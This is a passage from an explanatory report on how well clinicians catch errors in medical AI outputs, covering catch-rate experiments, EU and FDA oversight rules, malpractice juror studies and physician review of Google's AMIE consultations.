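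Judging first makes little sense for a record summary, because the clinician would have to read the record before opening the summary. She would lose the 3.6 minutes per case that Scout saved, or more than an hour over 20 patients. She could instead note what she needs to know before opening the summary. For the breathless man in the invented case, that might include recent travel and calf pain, and she would then check the record for both if the summary didn't mention them. This would take far less time than reading the whole record, but she would catch only the omissions she had thought to look for.

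## When a clinician's final say has real effect

Most of these countermeasures leave the final decision to the clinician. Her *formal authority* is her power to change or reject the AI's output before she signs. Her *effective authority* depends on how likely she is to notice a wrong output and reverse it. The physician who treated the breathless man had full formal authority over the AI summary but almost no effective authority over its omission of his flight, because nothing on her screen indicated that he had flown.

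Researchers can measure effective authority by giving clinicians some wrong outputs and counting how many they put right:

catch rate = wrong outputs the clinician corrects / all wrong outputs

The catch rate covers every wrong AI output, while RSR covers only those where the clinician would have been right alone. In the lung pathology trial, the pathologists had the final say in all 120 readings with a wrong AI label. They gave the right answer in 26, a catch rate of 22%, although their RSR was 65%. In 86 of the 120, they were also wrong without the AI, so lack of skill on those difficult slides limited the effect of their final say more than deference to the AI did.

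### Six conditions a hospital can test

The experiments suggest six conditions for a high catch rate.

| Condition | A finding that supports it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician can reach the source data and uses it | With wrong prescribing alerts, 83% of students who did not open the right reference page prescribed the dangerous medicine, compared with 46% of those who did | Count how many clinicians open the decisive note when the AI has left it out |
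| She forms her own judgment independently | Fewer physicians deferred to written explanations when they had made their own diagnosis first | Compare catch rates when she sees the AI's output before and after her own diagnosis |
| She has enough time | Pathology experts who followed wrong AI estimates made larger errors when they had 10 seconds per image | Measure the catch rate at the clinic's usual pace |
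| She has the relevant skill | False aneurysm marks misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones | Test her without the AI on the kinds of case it gets wrong |
| She gets useful feedback | Physicians still believed meaningless AI labels after seeing 60 patients' outcomes | Check whether she learns what happened to patients the AI rated as low risk |
| She can disagree without penalty | Kenyan clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after managers began comparing them with their peers | Compare how often she overrides right and wrong alerts with and without such rankings |

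The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. In Pesapane's mammography study, recording a reading first barely protected radiologists from a falsified category. The Kenyan managers also coached clinicians, so the rankings may not explain the whole change.

A weakness in one condition can cancel strength in the others, because catching an error takes several steps. Suppose a clinician opens the source data in 60% of cases with a wrong output. When she opens it, she recognises the error 70% of the time, and when she recognises it, she overrides the AI 80% of the time. Her catch rate is then

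0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 34%

The clinician's catch rate would rise to only 42% if the hospital removed every penalty for disagreeing, so that she always acted on what she found. It would rise to 56% if she opened the source data every time and nothing else changed.

A hospital could measure how often clinicians catch errors by using test records, which pose no risk to patients. If 20 clinicians each reviewed 50 test cases, five of which contained a planted error, they would have 100 chances in total to catch one. That is enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if their individual rates vary a lot.

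### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do and monitor it for malfunctions. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

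Awareness of automation bias does not guarantee that clinicians will catch errors, since the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial still followed planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how much time the clinician has.

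The EU AI Act has a stricter oversight rule, but only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately confirm such a system's result before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't require a second confirmation of a diagnosis.

Hospitals will also have to wait for the general oversight requirement. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring.

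The requirement could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make medical device rules the main framework for such products.

### What the United States requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Its purpose must also include letting the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

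FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the independent-review test, it recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and validated it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the patient.

Such information would help a clinician who wonders why a program recommends a drug. It would help less with the breathless man's summary, because the program had the phone note and left it out, so a notice about missing data would not have revealed the omission. The test concerns whether the software enables a clinician to review the basis of the summary. The physician could have done so by opening the record, but she had no obvious reason to.

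The FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of omission. It reasons that the bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information, and that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the independent-review test. The experiments on time pressure had mixed results, but a clinician with seconds to decide can hardly review how a program reached its answer.

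FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with another on 29 January. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as allowing companies to sell more products without prior FDA review. According to the National Law Review, FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, but added the urgency of the decision and the level of automation to its discussion of independent review.

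Under the current guidance, FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program that usually lists possible diagnoses may show just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The clinician still has to review and finalise the output, but she won't see the alternatives if the program wrongly judges them highly improbable. A list might not protect her either, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

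Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance requires evidence that clinicians catch the AI's errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the independent-review test. Other medical device rules can require evidence of safety and performance, but a program can pass a test of average accuracy even if clinicians miss most of its errors.

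### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

Liability gives clinicians another reason to follow or reject AI advice. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case. A 50-year-old patient came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

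Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, he made the same mistake, with the same consequences. Nearly 75% of participants (106 of 142) thought he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked once, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when he had looked twice.

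The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 22 percentage points higher after a single reading, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist in that case, but the relative increase calculated from the counts is 41%.

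An experiment that preceded the newer one, by some of the same researchers, tested how the AI's result affects blame. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports that 1,334 US adults took part. The table combines figures for a missed brain bleed from both experiments.

| What the jurors read | Jurors who blamed the radiologist |
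|---|---|
| **Earlier experiment** | |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | nearly 75% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

Most of the extra blame seems to have disappeared when either the radiologist first read the scan without the AI or jurors were told about the AI's false alarms. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) adds that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often it wrongly clears a scan reduced the share who blamed the radiologist from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that people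 tend to believe AI is more accurate than it is.

This pattern could discourage radiologists from disagreeing with the AI even when they have good reason to. Suppose the AI flags bleeds on 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrules every flag, she misses five bleeds, and a lawyer can point out each time that the AI found what she did not. If she accepts them all, she misses no bleeds, but 95 patients get a wrong report. Some of them may have a stroke caused by a clot and lose the chance of treatment with t-PA. Those patients are less likely to learn that a false alarm harmed them, so the radiologist may face less legal risk by following the AI even when overruling it would be better for her patients.

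An older mock-juror study by Tobia and colleagues also suggests that following AI can be legally safer. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* quotes their conclusion that the jury pool was surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine.

These experiments differ greatly from a trial, because participants read a short account and answered on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The 2026 experiment also tested only one kind of mistake. Its participants did not judge a radiologist who had followed a wrong AI result, so it can't show whether radiologists are blamed differently for wrongly agreeing with AI than for wrongly disagreeing with it.

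Reading twice may also protect radiologists more than patients. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. The experiment did not test whether radiologists miss less when they read twice, and Pesapane's results suggest that a first reading may not help much.

### Physicians who review an AI's consultation afterwards

Some AI systems interview the patient before a physician sees the case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested this arrangement with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. AMIE interviewed patients by text without giving them a diagnosis or medical advice. It then wrote a note with its findings, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

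An experienced primary care physician reviewed each case on a screen that showed the full conversation beside the note. The physician could edit the note and message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The researchers told these physicians to act as if responsible for the patient's outcome.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories and wrote notes under the same rules. Reviewers did not know whether a case came from the AI or a person.

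| Who took the history and wrote the draft | Leading diagnosis was right | Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| early-career physicians | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

(An automated rater judged the leading diagnosis. Independent physicians judged the edits.)

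Reviewers did catch some problems in AMIE's drafts. They removed invented or misremembered details, added tests, and sent patients to more urgent care than the draft had recommended. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected the invented details, but they base this on reading the edits, not on a count of errors caught and missed. Such details could affect the diagnosis. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder.

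Yet the reviewers' edits made AMIE's list of diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios and better in four. In the other 43, the quality of the list did not change. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this could be regression toward the mean. When raters give a draft a very high score, some of that score may be luck, so the next version will tend to score lower even if it is just as good. AMIE's drafts started with higher scores than the clinicians' drafts, so their scores could fall further. The reviewers may also have shortened notes that the raters preferred long, or edited with billing in mind. Their edits tended to improve AMIE's follow-up plans but made its choice of tests worse.

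The independent physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases. The reviewers had no special training, and some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. AMIE's questions covered only 64% of the warning symptoms on the scenarios' checklists, though this was more than either group of clinicians covered. A reviewer who read the whole conversation might still not know whether the patient had the other symptoms.

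Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. However, reviewers found the work demanding, perhaps because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

The study can't show how often clinicians catch errors in AMIE's notes because the researchers did not plant any. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

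### Whether the final say protects patients

One argument for giving a clinician the final decision is that she is well placed to catch certain mistakes. She may see that a patient looks far sicker than his test results suggest, or know that he never takes his tablets. Even a clinician who catches few errors might be the first to report that a program keeps making the same mistake.

However, these benefits depend on the reviewer. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that human review relies on people checking AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. The opposing view is that a clinician with the final say will overrule a more accurate AI in many cases where it was right.

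A trial with emergency calls in Copenhagen supports that view. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an AI that monitored calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The AI recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. But dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't, apparently because they often disregarded the alerts.

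The dispatchers may have had good reasons to disregard the AI's alerts. The AI didn't explain them, and a relatively high share were false. Each false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need it while another patient waited. Nobody has studied why the dispatchers acted as they did, so Hildt's suggestion that explanations might have helped remains untested.

A simple calculation shows when a final review improves accuracy. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *s* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy if

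*s* × (1 − *p*) > *f* × *p*

Suppose a clinician corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, her review improves overall accuracy as long as she changes fewer than 12.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. That limit falls to about 2.6% if the AI is right in 95% of cases, and to about 0.5% if it is right in 99%. A clinician whose review improves the results of a mediocre program can therefore make those of a very good one worse, even if she reviews both in the same way.

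In the lung pathology trial, for example, the pathologists corrected 26 wrong AI labels but gave wrong answers in 344 readings where the AI label was right. Compared with accepting every AI label, their final say would have reduced harm only if the average error they removed was more than 13 times as harmful as the average error they added.

That comparison favours the AI, because the researchers chose the cases and the AI had only four defined tasks. A pathologist in a hospital also has to notice when a sample is too damaged to read, or when the patient has a disease the program was not built to recognise. The count does not include any harm she prevents by noticing these problems.

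### Which decisions need a clinician

The best role for the clinician therefore depends on the task. A hospital could choose among four arrangements, and different results would support each one.

| Arrangement | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The clinician decides without AI | The AI makes her less accurate on these cases, or nobody has tested it on similar patients |
| The clinician decides with the AI's output | She does better with the AI than either does alone |
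| The AI decides clear cases and the clinician decides doubtful ones | The AI does better than the clinician with AI on clear cases, and reliably recognises the doubtful ones |
| The AI decides alone | The AI does better than the clinician with AI on every important type of case |

To decide whether a clinician should have the final say, a hospital needs at least three accuracy figures from the same cases: for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. Many experiments measure only one or two. The hospital also needs to know how harmful the errors are, since an AI that makes fewer mistakes overall might miss more of the dangerous conditions.

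The lung pathology results suggest that the third arrangement could suit those four tasks, because all of the AI's wrong labels were among its least confident cases. The researchers would first have to confirm this pattern with new cases. Pathologists who saw only doubtful cases might also lose skill from lack of practice with ordinary ones.

The Swedish screening trial used a more cautious version, in which the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial's results can't show whether the AI could safely clear the lowest-scoring ones alone.

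The fourth arrangement needs the most data, because the most serious errors are rare. If clinicians make a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, an AI would have to complete about 3,000 cases without one before researchers could be 95% confident that its rate of such errors was no higher. They would have to repeat at least part of that test after a major software update or a change in the patients the hospital treats.
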